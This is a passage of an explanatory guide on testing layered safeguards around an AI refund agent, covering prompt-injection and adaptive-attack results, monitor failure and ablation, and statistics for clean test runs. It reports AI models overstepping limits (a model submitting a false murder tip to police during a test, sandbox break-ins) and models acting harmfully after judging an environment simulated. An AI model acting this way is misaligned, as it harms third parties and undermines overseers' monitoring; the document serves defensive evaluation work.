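A verdict of "review" neither lets an action through nor stops it for good. GPT-5.5 gave this answer for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other layer. Yang scored every result in two ways, first counting "review" as a catch and then as a miss, and found five conclusions that changed:

- GPT-5.5's miss rate rose from 1.4%, by far the lowest of the judges, to an ordinary 9.8%.
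- Its misses had seemed less correlated with the other judges' misses, but that difference disappeared.
- Stacks with the rule layer significantly outperformed pairs of judges in 6 of 12 comparisons on one collection, then in all 12.
- Adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges caught 21 more actions, then only 13.
- The apparent benefit of combining judges from different companies shrank by half.

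Yang calls all of these reversals, though some are better described as changes in the strength of a result. In each case, counting "review" as a catch favoured the judge that sent the most decisions to review.

Whether "review" counts as a catch also affects which stack looks safest. If it does, the four judges together missed 5 harmful actions, while the rule layer and Opus together missed 7. If it counts as a miss, the four judges missed 19, and the rule layer and Opus still missed 7.

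The right way to score "review" varies by company, because it depends on what happens after the layer sends an action for review. It is a miss if nobody is on duty and the action goes ahead, but close to a catch if a careful employee examines every request. When the shop's code holds a €340 refund for staff, the shop should calculate the joint miss rate both ways until it has measured how many wrongful refunds its staff approve.

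### A test set shared by all the parties

Yang could run every layer on every case, which no party to the refund agent can do. The provider's log shows what its filters blocked, but not whether the bank would have caught the attempts they let through. The bank's log contains only payments that reached the bank. Pooling the logs would not supply the missing results, because once one layer blocks a request, later layers never check it. The attacks that every layer missed matter most, and they look like ordinary refunds in all the logs.

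Exchanging miss rates doesn't help either. If the four organisations sent the shop their figures of 10%, 10%, 5% and 20%, the shop could still only place the joint miss rate somewhere between 0% and 5%. To narrow that range, it needs each layer's verdict on the same cases.

The parties can get these verdicts from a shared test set. The shop writes a numbered list of harmful and harmless refund requests, using the order records to decide which are harmful. All the parties then run the cases with blocking turned off, so that each layer records what it would have done and passes the request on. They must do this in a test environment with a test bank account, because the attacks would otherwise succeed.

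Some layers can't just record an attack and let it through. If the model refuses a request, it writes no tool call for the later layers to check, so the tester has to insert the call the attacker wanted, such as a €150 refund to a new account. The same method works for a provider's filter that the customer can't switch off.

Each party returns a short file with the case numbers, its verdicts and the version of the layer that produced them. The verdicts need common names, and "skipped" and "no answer" must stay separate from "pass". The shop then puts the files side by side:

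| Case | Provider | Gateway | Shop's check | Bank | Result with blocking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0412 | Pass | Pass | Block | Pass | Only the shop stops it |
| 0413 | Block | Block | Pass | Pass | The provider stops it, and the gateway would have too |
| 0414 | Pass | Skipped | Hold for staff | Pass | Depends on the staff |
| 0415 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | The shop pays a wrongful refund |

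Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful cases, 7 end like case 0415 and 9 like case 0414. The joint miss rate is 0.7% if the staff reject all nine and 1.6% if they approve them all. At those rates, 400 attempts would produce about three to six wrongful refunds. The shop's limit is four, so its claim to stay within that limit depends on how carefully its staff review refunds, which the shop can investigate.

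The table also shows what each layer contributes. If the gateway never catches a case that all the other layers miss, removing it would not change the joint miss rate on this test. The shop might still keep it as a backup in case the provider's filter fails open.

The harmless cases show how often the defenses wrongly stop honest customers. If each of the four layers stops 2% of these customers, the whole stack stops between 2% and 8%, depending on how much the layers' mistakes overlap. Overlap helps here, because a customer whom two layers would both stop is refused only once.

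Yang's experiment suggests two precautions for writing the cases. Many of the harmful actions came with a human-written description that named the threat, so Yang hid the descriptions from the judges. In one comparison, the DeepSeek judge's misses on one part of the collection fell to zero when it was shown the descriptions. A case number such as "fraud-0412" could give away the answer in the same way if a filter can read it. The parties should also avoid cases that one of them has already used to improve its layer. The rule layer missed about 6% on the collections that its developers had used for tuning or corrections, and 52.9% on the one they had not.

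Confidentiality need not be a major obstacle, because anyone can calculate the joint miss rates from the layers' verdicts alone. Yang published every layer's verdict on all 1,119 cases but withheld the texts of the attacks. The provider and the bank could likewise share their verdicts without explaining how their layers work. They might still object that a list of cases their filters missed would help an attacker, so the shop would have to keep the combined table secret.

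A recording-only test can't capture every way layers affect each other, because when the stack runs normally, one layer may redact or shorten a text before the next layer reads it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared estimates built from individually tested safeguards with tests of the assembled stack. Wherever the data could show a difference, more attacks got through than the estimate predicted. The shop should therefore also run the cases with blocking on and check that the test bank account shows the payments the table predicts.

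## Testing the whole stack under attack

The shared test set contains only cases written in advance, but a fraudster whose story fails can change it and try again. A filter that catches 95 of 100 known stories has a 5% miss rate on that test. Once a forum post describes one of the five it misses, most fraudsters will use that story, and the miss rate will approach 100% even though the filter hasn't changed.

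*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured this effect for defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. On one small model, the most successful fixed attack on each defense worked on average 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. Some of the defenses that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones.

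Whole stacks have the same weakness. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three stacks of two to four layers on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions. At most 0.4% of the fixed attacks succeeded, but when they wrote attacks for each complete stack in its actual order, 8% to 11% succeeded. The four-layer stack gave little protection against the attacks written for it, which succeeded in 8 of 100 runs with all four layers and in 14 of 100 with none. That difference could be due to chance.

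### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed separate three things people may mean when they ask whether layers fail together. Separate vulnerability is whether an attacker who targets one layer at a time, rewording freely, can get the same harmful requests past each layer. Shared misses are inputs that two layers both let through with identical wording, and the correlation formula for two layers describes these. End-to-end success is what an attacker achieves against the assembled stack, and the shop's losses depend on it.

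A simplified example shows why the other two can't replace an end-to-end test. Suppose the gateway detects fraudulent requests only in short messages, and the provider's filter detects them only in long ones. An attacker wants ten wrongful refunds and writes a short and a long version of each request.

| Quantity | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate vulnerability | Attacks each layer alone, with the wording that suits it | All 10 requests get past each layer |
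| Shared misses | Gives both layers the same 20 messages | No message gets past both |
| End-to-end success, if the gateway forwards messages unchanged | Attacks the assembled stack | 0 of 10 requests succeed |
| End-to-end success, if the gateway summarises long messages first | Attacks the assembled stack | 10 of 10 requests succeed |

When summaries are on, a long message passes the gateway and reaches the provider as a short summary, which the provider's filter misses. The first two rows are the same with summaries on or off because neither measurement sends one layer's output into the next.

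### Seven safeguards on two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is fairly easy to mislead, and then around the stricter Llama-2-7b-chat. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and ran each attack three times. The automated attack used information about which safeguard was in place to search for wording that would get past it. A separate language model judged whether the answer was harmful.

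The table gives the share of requests that succeeded against Vicuna. The second attack was a different kind and used about a thirtieth as much search effort, so each column is best compared with its own top row.

| Safeguard | Main attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model, which classifies requests and answers as safe or harmful | 3% | 19% |
| Majority vote over several altered copies of the request | 65% | 19% |
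| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Filter for odd characters and words | 74% | 24% |
| Probe of the model's internal activity, middle layer | 73% | 21% |
| Probe of the model's internal activity, early layer | 75% | 21% |
| Added instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

Against the main attack, the guard model provided nearly all the protection. The majority vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference. Against the second attack, the guard model let through 19%, even though the attacker tried far fewer versions. With no safeguard, 22% succeeded, so the guard model added very little. The instruction that had seemed useless against the main attack worked best against the second. A company that tested with only the main attack would keep the guard model and might well drop the instruction.

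Simpler tests would have been even more misleading. The filter for improbable text blocked every request containing one ready-made attack text, but none of the 100 requests that the attacker had adapted. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but none of the 300 adapted ones.

The study covers small, old models and single-message attacks. It measured harmful answers, while the shop cares about harmful payments. The grader was also imperfect. When a researcher relabelled the answers that were hardest for the grader, success rates rose by up to 6 percentage points. That is too little to affect the guard model's result but enough to make the differences between the weaker safeguards unclear.

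### Why the study needed a baseline

If an attacker gets the same requests past two layers, the layers may share a weakness, or those requests may be easy to get answered. To find out which, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna three times with no safeguard present and compared which requests succeeded each time. The average correlation between pairs of runs was 0.62, which is how much agreement the attack produces by itself.

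Excluding pairs that involve the guard model, correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These are not strong evidence of a common cause, because the highest exceeds the baseline by only 0.026, while the three estimates of the baseline differ by up to 0.094. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the bare model removed 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards are still far from independent, but the experiment gives no reason to single out any pair.

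One repeat is not enough to set the baseline. On Llama-2, the first two runs had a correlation of 0.50 with each other, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third run lowered the average correlation between runs to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded that.

Measuring shared misses also requires a run without safeguards. On 800 shared prompts, the filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 because neither had blocked anything. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but almost all of those would have failed anyway.

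### Estimates from single layers

The usual shortcut is to attack each layer separately and assume that the stack fails only on requests that got past every layer. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, this gave an estimated success rate of 47%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled stack, 57% of requests succeeded. The best single layer of the six had let through 65%, so the stack helped, but by less than half as much as estimated. With the guard model included, the estimated and measured rates were both about 2%, too low to compare.

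The gap doesn't show that the layers weakened each other, because the estimate would fall below the measured rate even if the layers did nothing. The estimate counts a request only if six separate attacks on it all succeed, and each attack depends partly on luck. With no safeguard, one run succeeds on 74% of requests, but two runs both succeed on only about 67%, according to the correlation formula. The two text filters, which blocked almost nothing, show a gap of the same size, with an estimate of 65% and a measured rate of 72%.

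False refusals don't depend on an attack or on luck, because the requests are harmless. The researchers gave the full stack 100 harmless counterparts to the harmful requests. At least one safeguard refused 60 of them when tested alone. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. The added instruction and the majority vote both change what the model writes, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On another set of harmless requests, designed to provoke needless refusals, the stack refused 398 of 400. Ordinary customers would probably be refused less often, but the estimate from testing each safeguard alone was still much too low.

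Layered defenses can impair agents even more. Chen and colleagues found that a four-layer stack stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 legitimate tasks, compared with 32 without any layers. The stack blocked the attacks mostly because the agent had stopped working. The researchers traced 30 of the 38 task failures to interactions between layers. In a related test, one layer added a marker to a file number, so the next tool could not find the file. A two-layer stack let through 0.4% of fixed attacks, and the agent completed 31 of the 40 tasks.

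### Planning a test with four owners

The shop owns only one of the four systems it wants to attack, so it needs written permission from the provider, the gateway firm and the bank. The permission must state the dates, the accounts, the kinds of request, the maximum number of attempts and who can stop the test. Getting it may take weeks, and staff who expect an attack may watch more closely than usual. If the bank refuses, the shop can replace the bank's system with a program that accepts every payment, but the results then cover only the other layers. The testers must also confirm that the test system can't reach anyone else, because a test can affect organisations that never gave permission, as the 2026 cybersecurity tests showed.

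Next, the shop has to choose where to run the attacks. An attack on a staging copy, like the test environment for the shared test set, can run all the way to a payment without costing anyone money. The copy takes work to build, and it may lack an overnight job that the live system runs or have last month's filter settings.

The alternative is to send harmless marked requests through the live system. In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful if a marker phrase appeared in the final answer. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) used fictitious files as decoys. The shop could request a one-cent refund on a dummy order, payable to its own second account. This tests the real settings, but the bank may treat one cent very differently from €150. A sensible compromise is to run the attacks in staging and use a few marked live requests to check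 that staging behaves like the live system.

The test must run the layers in their real order, as the example of the summarised messages shows, and include the shop's standing instructions to the model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the instructions used on claude.ai than through the API with no instructions. Because the test covers one exact configuration, testers have to repeat at least part of it after a change.

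### How hard to attack

A success rate means little unless the shop also states how hard the attackers tried. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time. They also sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, word for word. Their stricter grader found no harmful answers when the model got one try, but when it got 100 tries, the grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

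Short tests of defenses are misleading for the same reason. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), one defense leaked secrets in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277. VentureBeat reported that, without added safeguards, one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

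Such figures go out of date quickly, so the shop needs results for the model it uses now. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the later Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts.

Before the test, the shop should set what the attackers know, how many attempts they get and when they stop. The shop's claim assumes fraudsters know the €200 limit but have no access to its systems, so the testers should have the same knowledge. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and lets the attacker know the defense's policy. This is a safer test if the shop expects its rules to leak, but it may make the stack look worse than it would against ordinary customers.

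*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting success at several numbers of attempts, chosen in advance, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards. The shop must also count attempts the way its claim defines them. If a fraudster sends 50 versions of one story, that could count as one attempt or 50, and the choice greatly changes the miss rate. Longer tests cost more in usage fees and skilled labor. The guard model's results suggest spending some of that money on a second kind of attack instead of more rounds of the first.

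### Disabling one layer at a time

Attacking the full stack doesn't show which layers the shop depends on. Hossain and colleagues sent 90 attacks through tool results and stored memory to an application that ran GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and had no defenses of its own. None succeeded. Azure's filter stopped 54, and the model handled the other 36 safely. The developers couldn't inspect or adjust that filter, and they might lose its protection if they changed providers.

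The testers should therefore log which layer stopped each attack. They should keep this log to themselves, because refusals that reveal the responsible layer to customers can help an attacker. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary reply, by contrast, gives an outsider no sign of success or failure.

In logs of this kind, each block is counted for whichever layer acts first. When Hossain and colleagues added their own checks to the application, those checks stopped 32 of the attacks and the number Azure stopped fell to 22, but no attack succeeded with or without the added checks. Likewise, *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) ran 100 requests through its four-layer stack, and one layer made every block. The other three might be useless, or they might guard against something that those requests didn't include.

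To learn what a layer adds, testers have to disable it and attack again. Hossain and colleagues did this with six checks on two open models. Removing the check on the user's message raised the success rate of direct attacks from 3% to 73% on one model and from 10% to 77% on the other. Removing any of the other five had no effect on direct attacks, though some stopped attacks that arrived by other routes.

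"Disabled" needs a precise meaning. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied a gateway that sends doubtful requests to a classifier. They ran 25,000 prompts with the classifier on, then switched it off in different ways and counted how many final decisions changed:

| What happens to doubtful requests | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| The gateway marks them as allowed, and later rules may still block them | 674 |
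| They stay unresolved, and the gateway blocks most of them | 135 |
| The gateway uses its built-in fallback, which treats them as malicious | 12 |

The classifier could therefore look important or almost irrelevant, depending on how the testers switched it off. A better method is to leave everything in place and force the classifier to return the same verdict every time. Forcing "malicious" changed 12 decisions and forcing "harmless" changed 140, so its verdicts could affect at most 152. The rules around it blocked nearly all doubtful requests regardless of its verdict. A much stronger classifier in the same position changed only 16 decisions, but it changed 1,015 when the researchers put it earlier in the gateway, where it influenced which requests counted as doubtful.

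For the refund agent, the most useful setting is one where a single layer always returns "pass" while the others run normally. The shop should report that setting with the result. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also ask for the share of attacks among the requests that reach the layer, and the number of those requests that its verdict can release.

For these tests, the shop needs one run with all four layers, one with none and four with a single layer disabled. With three repeats of 400 attempts each, the six runs total 7,200 attempts. Resending the messages from the first run takes less work, but it understates the danger because a real attacker would adapt to the gap. The shop should disable layers only in staging, since honest customers and its own money would otherwise go unprotected. If the provider won't switch off its filter, the testers can insert the tool call after the filter, as with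 the shared test set.

### Checking whether money moved

An attack can fool one layer without causing a wrongful refund. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) reports an attack that made one agent forge an approval in every trial, whether the later checks were on or off. The unauthorised action always went ahead with the checks off and never with them on. A tester who looked only at that agent would have recorded the same result in both cases.

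The model's words are also an unreliable sign of whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues found that one kind of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program checked the answers for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a model judged their content. Of the 50 answers they read, 31 only translated the request. The refund agent could similarly write "your refund is on its way" after the bank has rejected the payment, or apologise and refuse after the money has gone.

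The testers should count every wrongful payment on the test bank account's statement as a success for the attacker, whatever the layers logged. They should also send ordinary refund requests during the same test and count how many are paid. This takes longer than reading the agent's replies, and the testers must wait for the overnight job to resend any failed payments.

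## What silence and clean test results show

Suppose the bank's fraud check raised no alerts about the shop between January and March. A manager might conclude that nobody tried to steal from the refund agent. But an empty alert log has at least six possible explanations:

- No attack came.
- The check missed the attack. To the bank, the fraudster's payments looked like any other refunds.
- An earlier layer stopped the attack. The shop's own check rejected every fraudulent request, so none reached the bank.
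- The attack took another route. The fraudster asked for vouchers, which don't pass through the bank.
- The check was down. It failed open for a weekend, and payments went through without a score.
- The record got lost. The bank did raise an alert, but emailed it to someone who had left the shop.

Only the first and third are good news, and the third lasts only as long as the shop's check keeps working.

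### How much silence is worth

In *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence*, the philosopher of science Sober (2009) examined the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. He used the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly it does so.

If a monitor catches 80% of attacks and never raises a false alarm, it will always stay silent when there is no attack and has a 20% chance of staying silent when there is one. Its silence therefore favours "no attack" by five to one. If it caught only 1% of attacks, the ratio would be 1 to 0.99, and its silence would be almost no evidence. The slogan is therefore wrong in general, but close to right for a monitor that would probably stay silent even during an attack.

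Bayes' rule combines this ratio with how likely an attack was before the monitor's result was known. Suppose the shop thinks an attack comes in 10% of weeks. Out of 1,000 weeks, 100 would have an attack, and the monitor would raise an alert in 80 of those and stay silent in 20. It would also stay silent in the 900 weeks without an attack. So 20 of the 920 silent weeks had an attack, and silence lowers the chance that a week had an attack from 10% to about 2.2%.

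Now suppose there is only a 70% chance that the monitor is in the path of the traffic. It would then catch 56 of the 100 attacks (70% of 80) and stay silent for 44. The chance of an attack in a silent week would be 44 in 944, or about 4.7%.

Waiting longer may not solve this. The table shows the chance that a fraudster is at work, assuming that a fraudster who is present attacks every week and that a monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each attack as long as it is in the path.

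| | At the start | After one silent week | After four silent weeks | After endless silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor certainly in the path | 10% | 2.2% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 70% chance that it is in the path | 10% | 4.7% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

The figures in the second row stop falling because in 3% of cases the fraudster is at work and the monitor is disconnected, and silence can't rule those cases out. After a month, the shop would learn more from checking the monitor's connection than from another year of silence.

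The initial 10% is the least certain number. If the shop instead starts with a 50% chance of an attack, one silent week lowers it only to 17%, or to 31% if the monitor may be disconnected. A shop that can't justify its starting figure should repeat the calculation with several.

### Clean tests and the rule of three

Defenses that sometimes fail can also stop every attack in a test. Suppose the shop runs 300 harmful cases through its whole stack and none leads to a wrongful payment. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 74% if p is 0.1%, but only 4.9% if p is 1%.

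Statisticians often report the rate at which a clean run would happen 5% of the time, and call it the 95% upper bound. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, there is a shortcut known as the rule of three:

> 95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a miss

For 300 trials, the bound is about 1%, which is the miss rate the shop's claim allows. One miss in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The shortcut fails for very small tests. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one released model would have blocked all three of the cybersecurity incidents it studied in depth. For three trials, the exact bound is 63%, so classifiers that usually miss such attacks could have got the same result by luck.

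The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Zheng and Yang's 2,560 attack instances caused no harm, which would put the bound at 0.12% if they were independent. But they came from only 128 designs, and 128 trials give a bound of 2.3%. The shop could make the same mistake by testing one story with 300 different names and counting that as 300 trials.

Testers must also report every run for the bound to be valid. If the true miss rate is 1%, a tester who runs the 300-case test 14 times, with fresh cases each time, has about an even chance of getting at least one clean run and could report only that one.

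The test cases also have to resemble future attacks. Yang compared a rule layer with language-model judges and found that no combination of the rule layer and one judge missed any of 129 harmful actions. By the rule of three, each combination should miss at most 2.3%. But the rule layer's developers had tuned it on those actions. On 87 harmful actions from areas its rules didn't cover, the same combinations missed one to seven, or up to 8%, when Yang counted "review" as a miss.

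A fraudster who adapts violates the assumption even more, because the bound applies to the average over a fixed list of cases. A fairer trial would be a whole campaign, in which a skilled tester has a week to get one wrongful refund by any method. Few shops could pay for 300 campaigns, and ten clean ones give a bound as loose as 26%. The bound also stops applying when the stack changes.

### Very low failure rates

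Aircraft designers often have to show that a system will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies tested in parallel would still need 342 years. Butler and Finelli concluded from similar calculations that testing can't establish such rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if the only evidence about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. For the shop, if every miss rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, 300 clean cases give the stack about a 50% chance of stopping all of the next 300.

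The refund agent doesn't need aircraft-level reliability, but confirming even the incident rate of 1 in 10,000 that Irregular reports from its simulations would take 30,000 clean trials. A program can run that many in staging, but writing 30,000 attacks that differ in more than wording is much harder. The shop can verify the €200 limit by reading the code that enforces it instead, but any claim about a text classifier has to be limited to what testing can support.

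### "No link detected"

Medical researchers often mistake a failure to find something for proof that it isn't there. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a trial "negative" because it found no significant difference between two treatments. One trial they cited had 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. If the treatments had differed by as much as the researchers thought worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of detecting the difference.

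A company could make this mistake about its layers. Yang's rule layer and judges showed no significant tendency to miss the same actions, but that result alone doesn't show that they fail independently. Yang tried to show independence with an equivalence test, in which the researcher decides in advance which links are too weak to matter and claims independence only if the data exclude anything stronger.

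Yang measured the link with an odds ratio, which compares the odds that the rule layer misses an action when the judge also misses it with the odds when the judge catches it. A ratio of 1 means no link, and Yang set the acceptable range at 0.5 to 2. None of the four pairs passed. Three had so few joint misses that they would have failed even with a measured ratio of exactly 1. The fourth, the rule layer with Claude Sonnet, had enough data, but its interval, 0.36 to 1.35, extended below the range. When Yang counted "review" as a miss, that interval narrowed to 0.51 to 1.59, which is within the range. But testing four pairs gave four chances to pass by luck, and this pair no longer passed after a correction for that.

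Yang had planned a second, looser test, which required a correlation below 0.30. All four pairs passed it, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two judges that are strongly linked (odds ratio 8.5). Yang had decided in advance that the test would prove nothing if such a pair could pass it, and so discarded the result.

Yang wrote the plan after analysing an earlier set of verdicts, and knew that one pair's odds ratio, 2.19, was outside the acceptable range. Yang kept the range anyway, which makes the failure more credible, because a slightly wider range would have been easy to justify.

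For the least certain pair, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02. That range is consistent with no link, but also with a stronger link than the one between the two judges. Yang concludes that the study detected no link between the rule layer and the judges but did not establish that they were independent. A company that reports such a result should also give the interval, so that readers can see how strong a link the data are consistent with.

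### Estimating the attacks that nobody saw

When two layers examine the same traffic, the overlap between the attacks they catch gives some idea of how many both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and check what share is marked.

Suppose the gateway flags 40 attacks in a quarter and the provider's filter flags 30, of which 20 are on both lists. The provider's filter flagged half of the attacks that the gateway found. If it also catches half of all attacks, its 30 must be half of 60. In general:

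> estimated total = (first layer's flags × second layer's flags) ÷ flags in common

The two layers together found 50 different attacks (40 + 30 − 20) out of an estimated 60, so about 10 went unseen. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70.

The method assumes that the second layer is equally likely to catch an attack whether or not the first layer caught it. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 200 attacks, half easy and half hard, and each layer catches 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each layer then flags 90, with 65 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 125. The shop would think it had missed about 10 attacks, when it had missed 85. Attacks that neither layer can detect, such as requests for vouchers, don't affect the estimate.

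Yang's data can be used to check the method because the study's 560 harmful actions include those that every layer missed. The calculation treats the total as unknown.

| Pair | Caught by each | Caught by both | Estimated number missed by both | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 501 and 501 | 471 | 2 | 29 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 485 and 501 | 433 | 8 | 7 |

The estimate is about 15 times too low for the two judges, which tend to miss the same actions, but nearly right for the rule layer and one judge. The shop should compare layers that work in different ways and treat the estimate as a minimum, because it can't tell from the flags alone whether both layers miss the same actions.

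The second layer also has to receive the attacks that the first would block. In normal operation, the gateway blocks its 40 attacks before they reach the provider's filter, so no attack appears on both lists and the formula divides by zero. For text filters, the shop can send a copy of each blocked message to the second filter and record the verdict without passing the message to the model. Refunds blocked by the shop's code are harder to test because no payment exists for the bank to examine, so the bank would have to score a proposed payment without making it.

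False alarms also distort the estimate. If 10 of the provider's 30 flags were on honest customers and the 20 it shared with the gateway were real attacks, the correct estimate would be 40 attacks, all of which the gateway had found. So someone must review the flags before counting them.

### The false police tip

Companies also draw conclusions from the absence of outside complaints. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had the model invent example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the page's form, posing as someone who might have information.

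Anthropic found the tip on September 28, more than ten weeks later, and told the police on October 7. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The police had not known about the tip either, because their system had marked it as spam and it never reached the centre that vets tips.

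The spam filter limited the harm, but it also removed the most likely source of a complaint. If the tip had reached a detective, Anthropic might have heard about it within days. The lack of complaints over the summer was therefore very weak evidence that the tests were harmless.

Anthropic had been searching its records during those weeks. Some of the results were clean, and they could be accurate even though the records contained the police tip. On August 31, Anthropic reported that automated monitors had found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment for tests, in evaluations that ran inside its sandbox software. The tip would not have counted as a break-out, because the task itself sent the model to real websites. On September 9, after its first review had missed one of the four break-ins, Anthropic reported that a wider search had found nothing else as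 serious. The tip doesn't contradict that result, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and similar cases as significantly less severe than the break-ins, with minimal real-world impact.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) adds two details that may help explain the delay. Anthropic's review of old transcripts started with cybersecurity tests and reached lower-risk ones, such as the website task, last. That order is sensible, but for weeks the absence of findings about the website task showed only that nobody had looked. The task's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything "destructive", but did not prohibit submitting a form. A monitor that checked for breaches of those instructions might have let the tip through.

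Tests before a model's release can be falsely reassuring in the same way. Anthropic concedes that its audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the break-ins. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and that could not be solved using only the permitted targets.

After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the test that had produced it. By October 9 it had turned off internet access in all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. To confirm that, it has to test the monitors on examples of the behaviour.

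### Planted test cases

A planted test case is a harmless imitation of an attack, inserted into live traffic to check whether it triggers an alert. Airport X-ray software does this by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag. For the refund agent, a tester could pose as a customer and ask for the refund on a dummy order to be sent to an account that the shop secretly owns. If an alert reaches the manager responsible for responding, the layer was running, the request passed through it and the record arrived.

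In the earlier example, the shop gave the monitor a 70% chance of being in the path. If the monitor flags a planted case, that chance rises to 100% for the route and time of the test, and a silent week again lowers the risk of an attack to 2.2%. If the monitor misses it, the chance falls to 32%, and a second miss lowers it to about 9%. Two planted cases can reveal a disconnected monitor that months of silence would not.

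Three or four planted cases a day add up to about 300 in a quarter. If the stack stops them all, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1%, at 95% confidence, on the share of attacks that get through, though only for attacks like the planted ones. The testers should therefore spread the cases over every route, including the overnight job and the email to the accounts clerk, and keep writing new ones. Otherwise a filter may end up catching only the test cases. One person at each organisation should hold the list of planted cases, so that nobody freezes an account because of a test. The staff who handle alerts should not know which cases are planted.

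Planted cases test filters better than they test the model, because the model may notice that a situation looks artificial. Anthropic rebuilt the scenario in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious package and tried it on two newer models. They took harmful actions at rates the company calls concerning, but in every case only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real situations. The shop should be just as cautious about its model's refusal of a planted request if the request was worded more clumsily than a real fraudster's would be.

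### Signs of life and matching counts

A monitor can fail an hour after passing a planted test. To catch this, the shop can have each layer send a short message every few minutes, confirming that it is running and giving the number of requests it has examined since the last message. The shop treats a missing message as an alarm. The count matters because a filter can keep running while traffic bypasses it. A layer that reports zero requests on a busy afternoon has probably lost its connection to the traffic.

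The message should also name the version that is running. In Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches of requests for Claude Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the model-name field in each call's record. The switch affected 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another, so a comparison between the collections would partly have compared two models. On all 1,638 calls to the DeepSeek judge, the model name in the response differed from the one in the request. A team that logs only the model it requested can't tell which model its clean results came from.

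Finally, the parties can compare counts. Each one counts what it received and what it passed on, and the shop looks for gaps. With illustrative figures, one day might look like this:

| Records compared | Counts | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the shop sent; requests the gateway relayed or blocked | 3,000 and 3,000 | None |
| Requests the gateway relayed; scans the provider completed | 2,990 and 2,972 | 18 requests had no complete scan |
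| Refunds the shop's check approved; refunds on the bank statement | 444 and 447 | 3 payments took another route |

None of the layers would have raised an alert about these gaps. The 18 requests may have been too long for the filter, or the filter may have failed open for a minute. The three payments may come from the overnight job. Where possible, the parties should match reference numbers as well as totals, because one missing payment and one duplicate cancel out in a total.

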